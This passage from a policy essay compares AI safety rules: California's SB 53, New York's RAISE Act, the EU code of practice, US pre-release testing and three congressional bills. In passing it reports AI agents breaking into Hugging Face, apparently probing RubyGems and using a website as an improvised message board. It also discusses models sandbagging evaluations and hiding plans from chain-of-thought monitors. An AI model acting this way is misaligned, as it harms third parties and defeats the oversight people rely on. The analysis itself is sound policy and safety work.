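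Real companies also care about safety for its own sake, and their employees may resist a retreat. But the arithmetic explains why the law protects disclosure much better than it protects safeguards. A developer can rewrite its framework to remove nearly any particular safeguard, because it wrote those safeguards itself, but the legislature still requires it to publish a framework and to report its risk assessments when it releases a model.

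Anthropic's case for SB 53 holds up if the aim is to keep companies disclosing their safety practices, but not if it is to keep them from becoming less careful. A law could prevent a decline in care by setting a minimum standard that developers cannot change, or by requiring an outside body to approve any change that weakens a framework. Both approaches require deciding which safeguards are good enough, a decision SB 53 leaves to the companies.

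### New York's RAISE Act and California's next steps

New York came close to setting such a minimum. The RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the top fines to $1 million and $3 million. It goes beyond SB 53 by giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, which New York defines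 exactly as California does. Illinois, which has passed a similar law, uses the same definition, so developers would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face hack under any of the three laws.

California has begun to reconsider safety requirements it had dropped. State law now lets the government credential outside auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent verification and kill switches and to expand incident reporting, as Moses (2026) describes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Two of those ideas were in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. By early December, Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Unlike SB 53, the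 bill would require the leading companies to do something they don't already do.

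## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

SB 53 lets each developer decide which safeguards are good enough. The European Union also has developers write their own safety frameworks, but it expects those frameworks to keep up with the best methods available and lets a regulator judge them. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. A code of practice from July 2025 explains in detail how they can show that they meet those duties.

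### The law and the code

The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack.

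The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the code's safety and security chapter provides it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove it some other way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. CSET describes this as a presumption that they comply, but the chapter itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

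SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the duties began to apply a year before anyone could enforce them, and that models already on the market get a further year to comply.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The AI Act comes into force |
| July 10, 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
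| July 27, 2026 | An amendment delays other parts of the Act |
| August 2, 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce the duties for newer models |
| August 2, 2027 | The AI Office can enforce them for models released before August 2025 |

A week before the Commission published the code, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The 2026 amendment granted part of this request by postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment also widened the AI Office's powers.

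The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

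### From voluntary promises to a code

Much of the safety chapter began as company promises. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

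At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The code turns these promises into commitments that a regulator can check. Its most drastic measure allows a company to go ahead with a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. Even this measure closely resembles what companies had agreed to in Seoul. Because that promise was still largely untested in 2025, the measure codifies a stated intention more than an established practice.

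Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three earlier drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

The code got shorter during drafting. The first draft named six systemic risks that every company had to consider, and the final version names four: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research are no longer listed separately, though automated research still appears as a possible source of loss of control. The March draft had 16 safety commitments and the final code has ten, partly because the drafters merged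 some. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they said they had focused on streamlining and simplifying.

Developers had wanted a simpler code, and they had their own workshops with the drafters. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave big companies better access than everyone else. ASIS International reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". The final text nevertheless kept outside testing and deadlines for reporting incidents, neither of which developers routinely accepted in 2025.

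### How much of the code companies already followed

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and co-authors compared the March draft with existing practice. For each of the draft's safety measures, they searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for relevant passages. They found such passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

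CSET, by contrast, wrote that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices." Both can be right, because a passage in a company's framework shows that the company has addressed a subject, but the company may have promised much less than the code requires and may not have kept that promise. Similarly, most early backup cameras fell short of NHTSA's rule. Stelling and co-authors said they were not judging whether anyone complied.

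The table compares six parts of the final code with what the leading developers did in mid-2025.

| Part of the code | Practice in mid-2025 | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for dangerous abilities | Thresholds for all four named risks, and a reason why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Model evaluations | Leaders published results, but many companies tested little for large-scale dangers | State-of-the-art tests before release, with samples of the results for the AI Office |
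| Outside evaluators | Tests of some models, when the developer chose | Outside tests by default, with some exceptions |
| Security of weights | Leading frameworks tied security to a model's abilities | A defined attacker to guard against and a list of controls |
| Safety margins | Anthropic and Google DeepMind built buffers into some tests | A margin for every risk, with an explanation to the AI Office |
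| Incident reporting | Companies disclosed incidents when they chose to | A first report within 2 to 15 days |

The thresholds codify less existing practice than they seem to, since a review cited by CSET found acceptable levels of risk "almost universally undefined" across the industry. A framework might class a model as dangerous once it can help a beginner make a biological weapon, without limiting how likely a disaster may be after the company adds safeguards. Aviation regulators do set such a limit, requiring that a failure that would destroy an airliner have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight.

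The code requires developers to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable but lets them describe it in words such as "moderate". CSET still sees an advantage in making companies set their criteria in advance, because this keeps them from loosening the criteria just before a release. But a company can update its framework at any time if it records the change and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days, which weakens that protection.

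Safety margins have the same weakness. Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. It expects that better tools will add 10 points to the model's score after release, and its measurements may be off by 5 points:

level that triggers safeguards = 60% − 10% − 5% = 45%

Under the code, developers must allow for this kind of uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so a developer in a hurry could argue for a trigger of 58%.

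The code is most specific about evaluation. In another review cited by CSET, fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. Under the code, a company must test for all four named risks, with at least as much skill as the criminals it is worried about would have. It must also use methods that make a model less likely to deliberately underperform on these tests. One of the four risks, harmful manipulation, was an addition for OpenAI, which had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in its own framework in April 2025.

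Under the code, at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. METR, an independent research group, had noted that it tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 in a relatively short time. Four weeks is a long delay if a competitor is about to release a better model, although a company can do other work on its own model while the testers finish.

A developer can skip outside testing if a model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. The measures for testing after release are more unusual. Companies must give independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and usually cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.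 Researchers had asked for similar legal protection in a 2024 open letter, which suggests that companies weren't generally offering it.

The code requires companies to be able to resist outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. This closely follows a category in a 2024 RAND report, which Google DeepMind was already using to set its security levels. Companies must also guard against their own staff and models. However, the whole security commitment stops applying to a model once a more capable one is available for anyone to download. That makes sense for preventing misuse, because a thief would gain little, but it also means that as developers release more capable open models, other companies gradually have less to protect.

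The code also calls for companies to separate the executives who run research and products from the executive who monitors the risks, and to have someone else check both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. A rule can therefore codify an arrangement that is common in one industry and still make companies in another reorganize.

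### Who signed and who refused

More than 20 companies have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list has no Chinese developers.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Yet Meta had published a safety framework a few months earlier, and it had been willing to make similar promises to the White House and in Seoul, when no regulator would interpret them.

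xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means. It said that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright measures were an overreach. Google signed everything but warned that the rules could slow down approvals and expose trade secrets.

These objections were mostly about copyright, confidentiality and legal scope. None of the three statements includes a cost for any safety measure, and the code has no cost estimates like those NHTSA publishes for its rules. It is therefore hard to tell which measures were expensive and which companies disliked for other reasons. xAI's choice suggests that it found the safety chapter easier to accept than the other two.

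### A requirement that rises with the leaders

The stability control test stayed the same after 98% of existing systems could pass it. The code, by contrast, repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks at a given time. They define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

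On that definition, a company that follows the industry's usual methods may not be doing enough. A company can also fall out of compliance without changing its methods, because the state of the art has advanced. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model and keep them state of the art.

Suppose that five developers spend 20, 25, 30, 40 and 80 days of expert work testing each model for biological risks, and that more days mean better tests. The table shows how much extra work two rules would require if the four developers below 80 days would otherwise have kept their testing the same.

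| | Fixed minimum of 25 days | Match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader spends 80 days | 5 days | 205 days |
| Leader later spends 120 days | 5 days | 365 days |

The fixed rule affects only the slowest company, much as the stability control standard mainly affected cheap cars. The rule to match the leader keeps requiring nearly every company to do more. This rule would count as technology-forcing under Mashaw and Harfst's broad definition, even though it only requires what someone has already done. The code's wording could require more than that, since the forefront of research may include methods that no company has put into use.

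A rising requirement is also less likely to lock in the technology of 2025, because the code lets a company use a different method if it gets results that are at least as good. The parts suppliers BorgWarner and Delphi wanted the stability control rule to have the same advantage.

One reason to doubt that the code will work this way in practice is that it mostly applies the phrase "state-of-the-art" to measuring risk, including frameworks, evaluations, risk estimates and tests of whether safeguards work. The safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which the code defines broadly enough to include ordinary best practice. The introduction does say that appropriate measures will often require the state of the art, so the AI Office could argue that safeguards must meet that standard, but a company could reasonably disagree. The code would therefore push companies harder to find out how dangerous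 a model is than to make it safer.

No official list defines the state of the art. NHTSA could measure a car's rotation on a test track, but the AI Office would have to persuade a court that a particular way of testing a model was at the forefront and that the company should have known about it. The Commission has set up a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The taskforce could eventually agree on a list, though it might settle on whatever most members already do.

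A leading company that invents an expensive test may want its competitors to have to use it, but the company must then keep using the test itself, even if it later decides that the test isn't worth the money. A company that expects this might experiment less or keep quiet about what it has learned.

The clause is probably most useful against backsliding. A developer that removed a costly safeguard from its framework would have to argue that the weaker version was still state of the art, which would be difficult while other companies kept the safeguard. SB 53 does not require such an argument. If all the companies dropped the safeguard, the AI Office could still cite the research, but its case would be much weaker.

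### What developers changed

The best evidence that the code has changed behavior comes from incident reports. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI notified the AI Office. California's law did not require it to tell the state anything, but the code requires companies to report incidents such as cyberattacks within five days. OpenAI therefore probably would not have notified the office without European rules.

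It only partly succeeded. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had not formally reported another case. Independent researchers had found that in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, and apparently tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. It also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

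The Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents but is not very clear about how serious an incident must be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the word narrowly. The code does little to prevent a narrow reading, because its deadlines apply only after a company has noticed an incident and classified it.

That same week, OpenAI announced a new internal system for reporting misbehavior by its models faster. The law may have contributed, but so may embarrassment over the summer's incidents and criticism from current and former employees of AI companies. There is no equivalent of a carmaker's production plan to show what OpenAI would have done without the law.

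Other changes are even harder to credit to the code. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final code listed manipulation as a risk that every signatory must assess. The timing is consistent with the code's influence, but Google presented the change as a result of its own research. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work lined up with the code, but a company can write such a document without changing its work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had crossed its highest threshold for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards, but that threshold came from the company's own framework, which predates the code.

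The AI Office has had little time to enforce anything. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most capable models got extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could show much more about what the code has changed than anything the companies have published.

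Uuk also describes an open letter from several nonprofit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The code gives the AI Office much of the information it would need to start, including random samples from each relevant evaluation. But to judge whether a company's tests are state-of-the-art, the office would need people who can run such tests themselves.

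## US government testing before release and the bills in Congress

A US government team already tests AI models before release, though no law requires companies to cooperate with it. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By the summer of 2026, the government had gone beyond testing, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressing OpenAI to hold one back. By December, members of Congress had written three proposals that would put the power to block a model into law.

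### Testing by agreement

Under the 2024 agreements, a developer could release a model regardless of what the institute found. Taking part added little burden because the companies were already testing their models before release. It could also help them, since government experts may know things about weapons that their own staff do not.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

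CAISI is also small. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory testing, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too little to assess models systematically. If five developers each released four major models a year, CAISI could spend at most $750,000 on each one.

### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The agencies then had to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

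The order says that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the clause that matters most, but adds that a compulsory system would need the benchmark, because it lets the government measure when a model has become dangerous. The legal site Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system by order anyway, unless a new or existing law gave him the power.

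On June 12, the Commerce Department used existing export-control powers to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular product. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, three days before the letter.

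The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, probably because it is hard to identify which users of a website are foreign citizens. It restored them on July 1.

On June 26, before Anthropic's models were available again, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. OpenAI complied but objected to making such vetting the "long-term default." The government reportedly approved a wider release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

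The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Two months later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether participating companies can also share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests American models.

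### What was new and what it cost

By June 2026, at least Anthropic and OpenAI were routinely giving the government models to test. Even the 30 days may add little delay, because companies that signed the EU's code already plan for about four weeks of evaluation before a major release, and both sets of testers can work at the same time.

The power to stop a release was new. It is also much more expensive for a developer than testing. A rough formula gives the scale:

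lost revenue = yearly revenue from the model × (days of delay / 365) × share of that revenue the company cannot recover

Suppose a model would earn $10 billion a year. If the government takes it off the market for 19 days, as it did with Fable, and half the customers' spending goes elsewhere, the developer loses about $260 million. A 12-day delay like GPT-5.6's should cost less because the older model stays on sale. If the developer loses only a tenth of its revenue during the delay, it loses about $33 million. These figures are invented, but either loss would be far larger than California's maximum fine.

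It is just as hard to say how much the delays improved safety. Researchers have found ways around the safeguards of most leading models, so a workaround alone cannot explain why the government stopped these two. Without published criteria, other developers could not tell what they had to fix to avoid the same treatment.

That uncertainty may have done more harm than the lost weeks. RANE warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. This seems unlikely with a delay of two or three weeks, but it is more plausible if companies never know when they will be allowed to sell. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

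The government could also abuse this power. The James Madison Institute argues that if government permission is the only thing keeping a company from its revenue, an administration can demand concessions unrelated to safety. Trump's officials had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over limits on the military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports suspicion that the June letter was part of that feud. The evidence is circumstantial, and the government restricted OpenAI as well, but the suspicion can't be ruled out because the standard is secret.

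### The three proposals

Three proposals would replace this improvised system with a law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

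All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table sorts their main provisions by how close each is to what leading developers already do. The FRONTIER entries come from the July text, except those on evaluation and the power to block a model.

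| Provision | Proposal | Practice among leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | Standard |
| Report with each new model | FRONTIER | Standard |
| Incident reports to the government | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | State laws and the EU code require some |
| Evaluation by outsiders | All three | Common, but mostly on the developer's terms |
| Yearly audit of whether the company follows its framework | FRONTIER | Not standard, but the White House wants outside auditors hired by December 31 |
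| Government power to block a model | All three | New in June 2026, and not by the developers' choice |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | None seeks it voluntarily |
| Safety standards set by the government | SAFE AI | None |
| Government evaluators inside the company | SAFE AI | None |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI | None volunteers for it |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI | None |

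The audit entry shows how quickly expectations of developers are changing. California dropped yearly audits from SB 53 in 2025. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. If the developers comply, a law requiring an audit a year later will mostly codify what they are already doing.

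### FRONTIER: private inspectors with a license

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows heavily from SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and gives a company the same 30 days to justify a change to its framework. IAPP's *A Bipartisan Blockbuster Bill on AI* said an earlier draft would apply nationwide the approach the states were developing.

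The main addition is outside checking, which depends on a company's size over the previous three years:

| Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The audit, plus an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

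About five companies are in the top tier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post. A company must exceed both thresholds, so a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would be exempt from both checks.

Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the Commerce Department, would make the adequacy assessments. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the bill, says they would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The article says many of the necessary tests do not exist yet, and it argues for private verifiers instead of a larger CAISI in the hope that competition will produce them.

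Competition could also produce lenient verifiers, since developers would rather hire those. To prevent this, the July text requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's license if models it has passed turn out to lack adequate safeguards. But Commerce can't rely on disasters to reveal those models. If a verifier passes a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is still about a 90% chance that the model won't cause one in ten years. The threat of losing a license therefore works only if Commerce itself checks the verifiers' work, which again takes staff.

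The definition of "adequate" is also loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Aviation regulators would not accept a 1% chance of disaster for an airliner, regardless of demand.

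The July text would have closed one gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. California requires companies to report a loss of control only if somebody is hurt, while FRONTIER makes "loss of control" of a model reportable even without harm. The bill does not define the term, but it would be hard to exclude models that break out of a sandbox and attack another company. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A company that ignored a violation for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million in California.

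Trahan's December version sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte is still in talks with her but has not formally backed it.

### MONITOR: approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

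The bill would therefore be a major change from 2025, when developers could release whatever they liked, but compared with the summer of 2026, much of the change would be in the law rather than in practice. Companies would have a statute to refer to and a clearer basis for challenging a refusal, and the government would no longer have to stretch export controls to cover a website.

A developer might even prefer MONITOR to the present arrangement for that reason. But a law would be much harder to undo than an informal practice, which an administration can drop as quickly as it adopted it.

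Third Way compares mandatory testing of AI with the way the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The comparison does not work for cars, because American carmakers certify their own models as meeting NHTSA's standards, and the agency tests some of them afterward and can order a recall. Requiring approval before release would treat AI models more like medicines.

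An approval system also makes staffing much more important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint, apparently OpenAI's, in which the government must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block it. The institute points out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If CAISI fell behind, models would reach the public with little testing. Under MONITOR, a shortage of testers or officials would instead delay releases, hurting the developers.

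The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The SAFE AI Act takes the government approach.

### SAFE AI: evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet safety standards written by the government. This is the biggest difference from SB 53, which lets each developer decide what is safe enough. The draft would also cover models that a company uses internally for months before selling them. An approval requirement that applied only at release would come too late for that internal use.

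Schiff had praised a similar idea in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them (Schiff, 2026).

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary US law, a victim generally has to show that the company was careless or that its product was defective. Depending on the final wording, Hugging Face might have been able to recover its costs from OpenAI without proving either.

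Liability can give a company a financial reason to take a precaution that no rule requires. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm to outsiders from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected $40 million of harm a year, so a company that has to pay for that harm comes out $20 million ahead by installing it. Without liability, the company would bear the cost of the safeguard and save nothing. This only works for accidents the company can afford to pay for, since a bankrupt developer cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

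The most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them, and then keep to those limits. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. No leading developer observes such a limit now, although OpenAI's leaders called for something similar in November. Computing power would be easier to cap than capability, because officials can count chips and operations more reliably than they can measure capability. If companies propose their own limits, the provision's effect will depend largely on whether CAISI can reject limits that are too generous.

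The sponsors call the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), meaning states could set stricter rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Even if the president signed it in January 2027, the government evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. NHTSA gave carmakers longer than that to install cameras, but carmakers sell the same design for years, while Anthropic and OpenAI replace their best models within months. Congress is unlikely to pass the bill by early January 2027, when unpassed bills expire and their sponsors must introduce them again.

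### Whether support falls as the rules get stricter

Carmakers sued over automatic braking when a rule clearly required more than they were already doing. The December proposals are too new to show whether AI developers will respond the same way, but Anthropic and OpenAI took positions on several earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to release the model | Developer's position |
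|---|---|---|
| Early-access agreements, 2024 | The developer | Anthropic and OpenAI signed |
| Compulsory government testing, 2026 blueprint | The developer | Apparently OpenAI's own proposal |
| Outside evaluation, with blocking by court order, October 2026 draft | The developer, unless a court intervenes | Anthropic's own proposal |
| Government-vetted access to GPT-5.6, June 2026 | The administration, in practice | OpenAI complied but did not want it to become the default |

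The two companies accept a good deal of testing but object more when someone else has the final say. In June, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, which went well beyond existing practice. A few months later, it was circulating a draft bill that would have made it very difficult to block one.

Under that draft, which leaked in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous, and the court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

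The draft would require evaluators too, but they could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER's licenses are an attempt to prevent that. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's.

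So Anthropic would accept some costly duties that FRONTIER left out, but it resisted giving a regulator discretion. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after what happened in June, but Anthropic's position leaves the government with little power over a reckless developer. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

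How far a bill departs from existing practice thus only roughly predicts whether developers will oppose it. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against SB 53, which required little of them, partly because they feared different rules in every state. Several federal proposals addressed that concern. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) included a similar override, along with a duty of care and a power to block models.

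None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Developers may therefore oppose even the parts that match what they already do, because they would accept a federal regulator without getting a single national standard in return.

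## Whether any AI rule requires costly alignment methods

Most of the AI rules adopted or proposed so far concern frameworks, tests, incident reports and permission to release a model. They deal much less with alignment methods, especially those with an alignment tax that developers would rather avoid. No law in force in December 2026 requires a specific method of this kind, although the EU's code of practice comes close with its tests for loss of control.

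### Keeping written reasoning readable

The strongest models solve hard problems by first writing out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. A second model can read that text as it appears and stop the first one if it is planning something harmful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that such a monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it was not running at the time.

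The monitor is useful only if the model needs to write its reasoning down, uses language people can follow, and accurately reports what it is computing. A model might instead produce an answer first and then write a plausible justification, or hide information in its word choice.

The main burden of keeping a model's reasoning readable is what developers have to give up. They have to avoid designs that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it out, which could make it faster and more capable. They also have to be careful about training on the reasoning text, because a model penalized for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. This rules out an obvious way to improve behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories, acknowledges that supervising the reasoning directly might also make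 models reason more safely.

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger model reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but used more computing power overall. This finding comes closest to measuring how much extra computing power an alignment method requires.

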